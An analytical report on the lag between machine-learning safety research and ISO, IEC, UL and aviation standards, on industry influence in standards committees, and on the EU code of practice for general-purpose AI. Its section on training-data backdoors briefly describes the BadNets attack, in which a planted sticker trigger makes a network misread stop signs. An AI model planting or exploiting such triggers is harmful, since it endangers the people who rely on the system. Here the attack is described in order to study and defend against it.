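Burton and his co-authors outlined a safety argument for a neural network in 2017, and ISO/PAS 8800 required such an argument about seven years later, in December 2024. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in December 2013, and TR 5469 covered them about ten years later, in January 2024. Both lags are shorter if earlier documents are counted. UL 4600 required a safety case in April 2020, and ISO/IEC TR 24028, a general report on trustworthy AI from the same year, has a section on adversarial attacks.

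### Six findings and their dates

Each lag in the table runs from when researchers first made the finding public to when ISO, IEC or UL published a document that reached the grade in question. Drafts do not count. A finding counts as cited once a document describes the problem, even if the document names no paper.

| Finding | First published | Cited | Given as guidance | Required | Lag to guidance |
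|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | 2020, TR 24028 | December 2020, ISO/TR 4804 | Not yet | 7 years |
| Training-data backdoors | August 2017 | January 2024, TR 5469 | January 2024, TR 5469 | Not yet | 6 years 5 months |
| Distribution shift | 2000 or earlier | December 2020, ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020, ISO/TR 4804 | June 2022, ISO 21448 | 20 years or more |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 2014 or earlier | December 2020, ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020, ISO/TR 4804 | Not yet | 6 years or more |
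| Overconfident predictions | June 2017 | January 2019, ISO/PAS 21448 | January 2019, ISO/PAS 21448 | Not yet | 1 year 7 months |
| Safety arguments for machine learning | 2017 | April 2020, UL 4600 | April 2020, UL 4600 | April 2020, UL 4600 | About 3 years |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The entries for ISO/TR 4804 are based on the assumption that its annex on neural networks kept the advice in the eleven companies' white paper, which is likely because the two have the same title. Some of the prompts in UL 4600's long lists may move a guidance date back to April 2020. Distribution shift and the detection of unfamiliar inputs have no single discoverer, so their starting dates come from early works in TR 5469's bibliography: a paper on detecting concept drift from 2000 and a review of novelty detection from 2014.

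A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. The network classified ordinary signs correctly, so a normal test would not have exposed the attack. TR 5469 suggests removing the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean images, then retraining it briefly on data the developer has protected.

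A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about each of 1,000 images but gets only 800 right, a car that relies on the 90% figure will take too much risk. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) showed that overconfidence had become common in modern networks.

Two of the six findings have led to requirements, though the requirement for distribution shift is indirect because it comes from the general duty in ISO 21448 to monitor cars in use. The other four have not yet led to requirements, even after thirteen years in the case of adversarial examples. Averaging only the two completed lags would therefore make the process look much faster than it is.

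The choice of document matters most for adversarial examples. TR 24028 mentioned them within about seven years, but an engineer designing a safety function had little reason to read a general report on trustworthy AI, or TR 24029-1, a 2021 overview of robustness tests for neural networks. TR 5469 refers to both, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text cites TR 24029-1 for the division of robustness tests into statistical, formal and empirical ones. For functional safety engineers outside the car industry, ten years is probably the fairer figure.

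### Citations and influence

Citations alone do not establish whether a paper influenced the text. TR 5469 warns that a model's confidence "requires careful calibration to a probability", but its bibliography does not include Guo and colleagues' paper. It also recommends an overall argument for safety without citing Burton's 2017 paper. It does cite *BadNets*, but in a discussion of how adversarial examples become more practical when models are widely shared. It cites a different paper for poisoned training data.

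Standards bodies can also give guidance before they cite any research. ISO published advice on confident but wrong outputs in 2019, more than three years before it first cited research on the subject. The advice may have come from engineers' experience with radar and cameras, in which case the 19-month lag in the table is a coincidence.

Even the printed dates can be misleading. TR 5469 lists Madry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training twice under 2018, when a conference published it, and once under September 2019, the date of a revised version. The researchers first posted it in June 2017, so a lag measured from September 2019 would be 27 months too short.

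### Where the time went

The table divides three of the lags into stages. The last column uses the same starting point as the one before it, although Koopman and Wagner developed UL 4600 from their own research, not Burton's.

| Part of the lag | Adversarial examples to TR 5469 | Safety arguments to ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety arguments to UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a project | About 4 years or more | About 4 years | About 1 year |
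| Drafting | 6 years or less | 35 months | 20 months |
| Vote and publication | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| From advice to requirement | 35 months so far | None | None |

ISO and IEC created their AI subcommittee in 2017, so it could not take up adversarial examples until almost four years after the first paper on them. The rest of the wait for TR 5469 is hard to separate from the time spent drafting it. Sixteen months passed between the complete draft of June 2022 and the final vote. According to a catalogue entry, the report was due on 9 June 2023, and ISO and IEC published it seven months late.

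The dates for ISO/PAS 8800 are clearer. DIN gives 10 September 2021 as the project's start date, and the Serbian standards body gives 13 December 2024 as the publication date, 39 months later. ISO had a nearly finished draft in August 2024, so voting and publication took at most about four months. More than 39 months had passed between Burton's idea and the start of the project.

The step from advice to requirement is the least predictable. The Estonian standards body dates the first SOTIF document to 10 January 2019, and ISO replaced it with a full standard 41 months later. ISO took more than four years to turn ISO/TR 4804 into a technical specification. In both cases the detailed advice on machine learning stayed informative, so a committee can complete this step without making the research binding.

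ISO/PAS 8800 skipped the step because it contained requirements from the start. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. The Serbian entry shows that ISO abandoned two preliminary projects for a version in parts, and ISO registered the two current projects only in October. If their final votes come as late as the rules allow, the full standard that replaces the document will appear at least twelve years after Burton's first paper.

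### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers started earlier than ISO's car committee and have still not finished. EUROCAE, a European organisation that develops standards for aviation equipment, and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in June 2019, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The committee's main document, called ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE, describes how to develop and check machine learning components for aircraft and air traffic control.

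The committee meant to produce its first report, on the shortcomings of existing standards, within six months. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) came out after 22 months, on 30 April 2021, though EUROCAE dates its own version to the end of 2020. The second report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), followed in December 2024. It is a 25-page classification of AI technologies and, by design, gives no guidance.

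Work on the main document had advanced much further by then. In May 2022, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) described the development process intended as the document's core. The document was then called AS6983, for "aerospace standard", but SAE has since changed the label to ARP, for "aerospace recommended practice". About 40 people in Brazil and more than 100 online reviewed draft 5B at the committee's 24th full meeting in December 2023 (SAE Update, 2024).

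SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, as the committee reported in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from the wider industry from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026.

The target date has moved repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. By August the committee had changed this to June 2026, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. The project has lasted seven and a half years so far, more than twice as long as ISO/PAS 8800 took.

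The committee has also limited the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades software from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic on a large passenger aircraft, down to E, and the first issue stops at level C. It also leaves out information security, including adversarial attacks and backdoors. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security, also for the end of 2026, and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

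Regulators have acted without waiting for the finished text. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace agreed on evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose a level D function because the pilot makes the decision and a bad suggestion does little harm. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, cited the draft of ED-324 when it proposed rules on AI in 2025. Engineers can therefore use the committee's work before it is published, and publication dates do not record that earlier use.

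### Unsettled science

The simplest explanation for the delays is that researchers had not found methods good enough for a standard to require. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing methods were inadequate for AI systems and that most of the problems researchers had described in 2016 were still unsolved. They also found that safety research mainly covered simple systems, while developers were combining several large models in one product. By the time a committee agreed on tests for a single image classifier, manufacturers could already be using more complex systems.

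In its guidance for aircraft, EASA asks applicants to quantify how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. A separate research project is still investigating practical ways to do this (Bezzecchi et al.). EASA also does not currently allow machine learning at levels A and B, because there is little operating experience and no accepted way to justify such use.

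Lack of knowledge better explains why standards didn't require defences than why they didn't require tests. By the end of 2014, researchers could create adversarial examples with little computation, so a committee that didn't know how to prevent them could still have required manufacturers to measure and report their effect. Lack of knowledge is an even weaker explanation for the missing requirements on distribution shift, which researchers had studied since at least 2000.

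### Consensus and volunteers

Voting periods account for little of the delay. In all three lags in the table, the final vote and publication together took three or four months. Agreeing on a text that can pass the vote takes much longer. If the aviation committee spent the eleven months between its two planned ballots on the 1,800 comments, it had to settle almost 40 a week, and some probably contradicted each other.

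*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012), an economics paper, examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. The task force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts of interest that arose as the internet became commercial. His data concern standards that let products work together, where a company can gain a great deal if the committee adopts its technology. A safety committee has less of this conflict, but a carmaker still has reason to resist a requirement that its own product would fail.

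Committees also depend on experts who have other jobs. EUROCAE has 12 staff and about 5,000 experts. Its 48 active groups held 257 meetings in 2025, or about five each. The full AI committee met about once every two months in its first four and a half years, though its subgroups may have met more often.

Much of the aviation committee's delay may come from the ordinary pace of standards work rather than from the science. In 2019, the year it set up the AI committee, EUROCAE also set up a group to update its standards for the systems that airports, airlines and air traffic controllers use to coordinate flights. EUROCAE had first published those standards in 2008, so the subject was not new, but the group's first two updates appeared only in 2025. Six years is therefore not unusual even without machine learning, although a third group from 2019, on detecting unauthorised drones, was faster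 and published its first document in 2021.

### Slow deployment

Companies have little reason to send experts to a committee before they have a product to sell. This fits aviation, where the FAA did not begin to examine machine learning until around 2021 and started with a function that only advises the pilot. It may also help explain the quick start of UL 4600, because several companies were already testing driverless cars on public roads in 2018.

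But it does not fit ordinary cars, where deployment seems to have outpaced ISO 26262, as the engineer at Analog Devices noticed. Nor does it fit the aviation committee, which began before there was much to certify and has still taken more than seven years. Demand for a standard probably affects when a project starts more than how quickly it finishes.

The dates suggest that different parts of the lag have different causes. The long wait before a project starts depends mainly on whether someone with enough support proposes one, as the eleven companies did within two months of their white paper. Once a project exists, the most likely causes of delay are the work of reaching agreement and volunteers' limited time. Unsettled science matters most at the last step, when a committee must decide whether a measure is reliable enough to require.

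### Delay as a filter

Some delay is useful if weak ideas fail before a committee can adopt them. Many defences against adversarial examples looked good when they appeared but failed within a year or two. A standard requiring one of them in 2016 would have forced manufacturers to spend money on protection that did not work, possibly until the next revision.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2012) analyses this argument with a mathematical model in which each side holds out for its own proposal until one gives up. A side with a better proposal has more to gain and can hold out longer, so delay does tend to favour better proposals. But everyone loses by waiting, and in some conditions immediately choosing a proposal at random would give a better result. A neutral party who can break a deadlock can improve on both.

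Delay filters out findings that don't hold up only if someone checks the research again before publication. TR 5469 added no research after 2021, and when it was published it still included a defence that researchers had broken more than seven years earlier. The last two years of delay therefore filtered out nothing and left the text more out of date.

Standards committees have more reason to wait before adopting remedies than before adopting findings about failures. Researchers have broken many defences, but nobody has refuted the findings on adversarial examples, distribution shift or overconfidence. A committee could require tests for such failures soon after other researchers confirm them and let the manufacturer choose the remedy. The test in TR 5469 for defences that transform the input image already works this way.

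## Who wrote the standards and how far industry shaped them

A rule that makes manufacturers test for a known failure costs them money, and many of the people who decide on such rules work for manufacturers. Few standards bodies publish their experts' employers, so the number is hard to establish. The most detailed figures are for JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to write standards for the EU's AI Act. JTC 21 wrote none of the vehicle standards, so its figures are only a rough guide to who may have sat on the committees that did.

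### Membership figures

For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on JTC 21. It added a few others who were linked to the committee by conference pages or other people's posts, for a total of 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The group does not break down the other 29.

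The sample covers only some of the registered experts. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts their number at more than 200. The method may overcount consultants, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly do not, though CEO, the campaign group, saw no reason to suspect a bias.

In that response, the Commission acknowledged that most participants came from industry. But a year later, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, but gave no exact shares or response rate. The results are on a platform for members.

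The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. A self-employed consultant could answer "independent" on the questionnaire, while the campaign group could count the same person as a consultancy. If none of the unexplained 29 worked for industry, reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants would turn industry's majority into a minority.

The table adds figures for the national committees that send delegates to JTC 21.

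| Committee | Source of the count | People | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| France | Corporate Europe Observatory | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| Netherlands | Corporate Europe Observatory | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| Britain | Corporate Europe Observatory | 89 | About 50% | About 20% | 2% |
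| Britain | BSI, 2023 | 118 | 40% | 24% | 4% |

The campaign group's figures for French and British industry shares come from Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Jones and Tan presented BSI's own breakdown, in which large companies have 18% of the seats, smaller ones 14%, consultancies 8% and "individual experts" 16%. If most of the individual experts are freelance consultants, industry has just over half the seats, much as the campaign group found. Civil society has 4% or less in both British counts.

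Less is known about the committees behind the vehicle standards. UL 4600's 31-member panel included regulators and a consumer group as well as companies. UL Standards & Engagement's *Intent and key principles* lists Germany, Sweden, China and Japan among the members' countries. Anyone else can register as a stakeholder and comment, but not vote. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* reports more than 25 countries, a figure that covers both members and stakeholders. Published descriptions show that this panel and the group of experts behind ISO/PAS 8800 were both mixed, but give no breakdown of their membership.

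SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee that produced TR 5469, is slightly better documented. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The most recent study the group found on ISO as a whole was from 2004. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%.

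### Who speaks in the meetings

A seat on a committee does not guarantee influence. Ingvarson (2025), a researcher at Lund University, studied this in *Who influences standardisation processes?* by joining ISO, European and Swedish groups as an ordinary expert, mostly on risk management and security. Ingvarson told the other members about the research. The study draws on notes from almost 100 activities between September 2020 and December 2023, about 300 hours in all, and every meeting was online.

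One ISO group was considering whether to revise ISO 31000, a widely used risk management standard. Ingvarson counted how often each of the group's 49 members spoke or wrote in the chat over 38 meetings. The five most active members made 46% of the 1,784 contributions, and the top ten made 72%.

Fluent English speakers made up 75.5% of the group and made 90.8% of the contributions, averaging 2.4 per meeting against 1.0 for the others. However, Ingvarson judged fluency from what people said in the meetings, so a quiet member may have seemed less fluent. Whether English was an official language in a member's country made no statistically significant difference.

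Contributions in meetings are also an imperfect measure of influence on the text. The Japanese institute AIST, for example, influenced TR 5469 through a written guideline.

Ingvarson's notes describe how individuals steered the work. Chairs set the agenda and decided when discussions ended, and some opened a topic by giving their own opinion. Experienced members could end a discussion by claiming that another committee had already dealt with the subject, even when this was not entirely true. Committees welcomed some technically sound proposals, then rejected them at a later meeting because nobody was there to defend them. A university researcher who can attend only one meeting in three could easily have a good proposal rejected this way.

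Ingvarson could not confirm who each member worked for, so the study does not establish whether company employees dominated. Ingvarson also notes that risk management is less commercially competitive than many technical subjects. Members therefore had less reason to hide their motives than carmakers might have.

Ingvarson repeats a criticism from earlier papers that too few risk scientists help write risk management standards. Machine learning standards may have a similar gap. A specialist in adversarial attacks would probably have objected to TR 5469's advice on defensive distillation.

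### How companies gain influence

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs, which companies can afford more easily than charities. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and collecting feedback is a full-time job. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. On a committee of that size, a company that pays one engineer to draft full time supplies at least a fifth of the writers.

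The EU partly offsets this advantage by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in all subjects. They can take part in JTC 21 but have no vote.

National bodies cast the votes, but a company with offices in several countries can join the national committee in each. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies can also pay consultants, who do not have to name their clients. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. A delegation leader must present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence that position while the committee is forming it.

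Whoever writes the first draft of a standard decides what the other participants debate. Companies often have an internal policy they can offer as a starting point, and a standard close to that policy will be cheap for them to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of those editors represented companies. Mobileye and the eleven companies behind the 2019 white paper had the same advantage with their documents on driverless cars.

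Standards committees work by consensus, so their leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition, which takes time. The delay benefits any company that would prefer no requirement. If thirty national bodies vote on an enquiry draft, eight votes against it are enough to stop an International Standard. A single company would struggle to persuade eight national bodies, but an industry united in its opposition could do so.

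The Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the AI committees often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover, which caused delays. It does not blame companies in particular.

Some participants earn money from a standard after publication. UL's *Autonomy safety training for engineers developing self-driving technology* advertises a workshop on UL 4600. Edge Case Research, the company Koopman co-founded, sells tools and services for testing autonomous vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. Consultancies can charge clients for help with any standard that leads to a certificate. This financial interest favours standards with many documented steps, which an auditor can check more easily than how often a detector misses a pedestrian. It does not necessarily make standards weaker.

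### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented attempt by industry to shape a text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including areas such as policy, planning, risk assessment and internal audits. The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and JTC 21 had to write a standard for it. An expert who sat on both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

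Adoption would have brought ISO's idea of risk into the European text. ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company might sell software that rejects qualified applicants with a disability. If it considers only risk to itself, it can weigh the cost of complaints against the profit from sales. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company loses no money.

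The attempt failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

The claim that technology companies led the push comes from an anonymous source. The mismatch with the AI Act is better supported, because both the Commission and Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair at the time, confirmed it publicly. Hallensleben also said that, more generally, global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones and many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

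Bitkom, the German digital industry association, openly asks the Commission in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* to use existing industry practice wherever possible. This would avoid duplicated work but also make current practice the measure of what is safe enough.

The evidence that industry shaped the vehicle standards is less direct. UL 4600 accepts in-house assessors, and ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems already under development. Both provisions suit manufacturers, but this does not show that manufacturers asked for them. UL Standards & Engagement does not identify who proposed dropping the separate standard for driverless trucks.

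### The case for industry members

The Commission calls industry's large share of the seats "a functional feature" of technical standards. Companies know how their products work, will have to follow the standards, and hold data that outsiders rarely see. For example, only the operator of a driverless taxi fleet may know how often its cameras miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects. A committee without such companies could easily require a test that is impractical or that misses the most common failure. But these are stronger reasons to ask companies for evidence than to give them most of the votes.

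Groups outside big business also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

Academics led two of the main vehicle standards projects, Koopman for UL 4600 and Burton for ISO/PAS 8800. Both also had ties to industry, since Burton had spent years at Bosch and Koopman had his own company. Their careers probably helped them, because each knew both the research and the people who had to accept it.

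Both documents led by academics leave acceptable error rates to the developer. If company authors were the main reason that standards lack numerical limits, these two documents should contain more of them. Companies took part in both projects, however, so their influence may still explain the missing limits. The variety of products or the lack of reliable methods may also explain them.

Industry resistance is a better explanation for some gaps in the standards than scientific doubt. ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, and UL 4600 makes an outside assessor optional. A committee could fix both without new research.

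### The Ombudsman inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees JTC 21. It wanted the public to know who the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and to be able to read minutes and working documents. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude any company that sells AI. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a duty to disclose them would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

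The Commission also described its checks on the committee, where seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers. In February 2025 officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission can refuse to recognise a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after recognition. These checks are more likely to catch a text that conflicts with the AI Act than a weak test that the Act permits, because the Commission does not interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements.

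The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026 that important issues remained, particularly over transparency (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, because the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more openness and made several suggestions. Her decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether industry has too much influence in JTC 21.

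### Secrecy and price

CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents be shared outside the bodies involved in the work. Their code of conduct forbids participants who use information from outside the official minutes to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The Commission cites data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping minutes and member lists private. Confidentiality may also help an engineer admit a weakness in an employer's product. But it prevents outsiders from checking the anonymous account of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 or finding out who removed a requirement from a draft.

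Even the Commission cannot look up the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Outsiders can apply to join through their national body or comment on a draft during its public enquiry, although the committee has usually made its main choices by then.

JTC 21 has been more open than most committees. It has a public website and a newsletter, and in 2024 its chair published an overview of its projects. UL was more open with the text of its standard, and allowed the public release of the December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600. Anyone can compare that draft with the first edition to see what changed, though not who asked for each change.

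Most standards bodies sell their standards. Underwriters Laboratories sells UL 4600 too, but says anyone who registers can read it online for free. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards already cited in the EU's Official Journal, not drafts or minutes. The ruling does not cover voluntary standards that don't form part of EU law, so a cyclists' group that wants to check what ISO/PAS 8800 requires of carmakers has to buy the full text.

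## First standards and codes for general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

The developer of a large language model can't list in advance what people will use it for, whereas a carmaker knows that its pedestrian detector has to find pedestrians. Europe has responded with a code of practice that a group of appointed experts wrote in nine months. The formal standards committees in Europe and at ISO/IEC work more slowly, and US agencies offer voluntary guidance. AI companies have also adopted or proposed some safety measures without waiting for a standard.

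### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models and adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as adequate. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, just as a machine builder must if it does not follow the harmonised standards.

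Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, and Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their subjects as risk assessment, technical measures and governance. The code was due in May, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP, and came out on 10 July 2025. Even with the delay, it took less than a quarter of the 39 months that ISO/PAS 8800 took. The experts could work quickly because they decided on the wording themselves, without needing votes from national bodies.

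The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a cycle of work for each provider:

1. The company writes a safety framework. It defines tiers of risk, states what protection each tier calls for, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
2. During development, it runs quick tests at trigger points that it has chosen and justified, such as a certain amount of training computation.
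3. Before release, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protection and assesses the risks again.
4. It reports its measures to the Commission's AI Office, monitors the model in use and keeps track of serious incidents.

Most of these measures have clear forerunners, though a forerunner is not always the source.

| Measure in the code | Earlier research or practice | Evidence of a link |
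|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with risk tiers | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both 2023 | Strong: the structure is nearly the same |
| Tests at trigger points during training | Anthropic's 2023 policy, which called for tests whenever effective computation grew fourfold | Moderate |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) | Strong: two of the code's drafters were co-authors |
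| Identify, analyse, judge and reduce risks | ISO 31000 and similar risk management standards | Weak: the steps are common to many fields |
| Reporting of serious incidents | The AI Act itself | Certain: the Act requires it |

The two drafters were Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group. The idea took about two years to go from a research paper to an official code, with the paper's authors among the drafters, as Burton was at ISO.

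*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published while the code was being drafted, asked 76 experts about 27 possible measures. The three that stood out were incident reporting and security information sharing, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The code addresses all three subjects, but its first draft appeared a month before the survey, so the agreement may only mean that the experts and drafters knew the same literature.

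On the scale of uptake, these measures are requirements for companies that sign the code. Their strength depends on the company, however, because each one defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them to the AI Office, a check that UL 4600 lacks. Signatories must also keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so new research can change what they have to do without a revision of the text. But a company and a regulator could easily disagree about which research is settled enough to count.

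METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and helped develop the first company frameworks in 2023, wrote a framework that marks which passages derive from the code (METR, 2025). It also gives METR's interpretation of some of the code's more general wording, such as the duty to describe safety processes at a high level.

The code's influence on companies is harder to measure. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on the same four. Google had assessed weapons and cyberattacks before the code existed, but it added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out. That timing is consistent with the code having influenced Google, but doesn't prove it.

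The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter doubted that the Commission was ready to apply it. They had written it for 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, review the chapter about every two years and expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The AI Office could enforce the underlying rules for new models from August 2026 and for older ones from August 2027, according to a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC (*European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe.

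### The charge of privileged access

In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused large technology companies of lobbying the Commission to weaken the unfinished code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their finding that these companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". One advantage was a series of workshops where model providers met the chairs separately.

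The Commission had announced these workshops at the start. It explained that providers were the main users of the code and promised minutes to the other participants. In July it emphasised that academics, small firms and civil society organisations had contributed. The chairs also described several rounds of feedback from different groups.

These statements show that other groups could comment, which the critics did not dispute, but not that a charity with one written submission had as much chance to persuade a chair as a company that attended a workshop. There was a reason to meet providers, because they know things about their models that the drafters could not learn from anyone else. The Commission could have reduced the imbalance by holding similar workshops for independent researchers and civil society.

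### Harmonised standards and the postponement

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models, while the AI Act's harmonised standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, including systems built on those models. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, where industry and consultancies held about half the seats, missed the deadline. Its quality management standard, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025.

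Companies therefore faced a legal deadline without the standards meant to guide compliance, so the EU moved the deadline. An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement spares companies from guessing what compliance means, but it also lets slow work on a standard delay a law, so companies that dislike the law have a reason not to hurry work on the standards.

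### ISO/IEC work and the Oxford interviews

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee behind TR 5469, wrote most of its standards with systems narrower than general-purpose models in mind. Its 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, does not specifically address language models. The committee has been adding newer terms to its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and has a project on red teaming (ISO/IEC 42119-7), in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An IEEE project, P3419, is meant to set criteria for evaluating language models.

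*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, published in June 2025 by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, examined whether traditional standards bodies are suited to setting standards for frontier AI. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. They spoke to people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people at competing organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use standards. This variety mattered because people who write standards have an interest in there being more of them. Ziosi also had direct experience of the main alternative, the EU code, as a vice-chair of its group on risk assessment.

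The interviewees thought international standards could help somewhat, but they described four obstacles.

Few companies adopt the standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI in an organisation. Consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certificates are also less useful for a model that changes often, because they can soon become outdated.

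**Fairness depends on values and law.** Under a US rule of thumb, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group may indicate discrimination. If software shortlists 50% of men, it should shortlist at least 40% of women. One interviewee said that applying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Fairness is even harder to standardise for language models, because reference letters that praise women for kindness and men for brilliance have no selection rates to compare.

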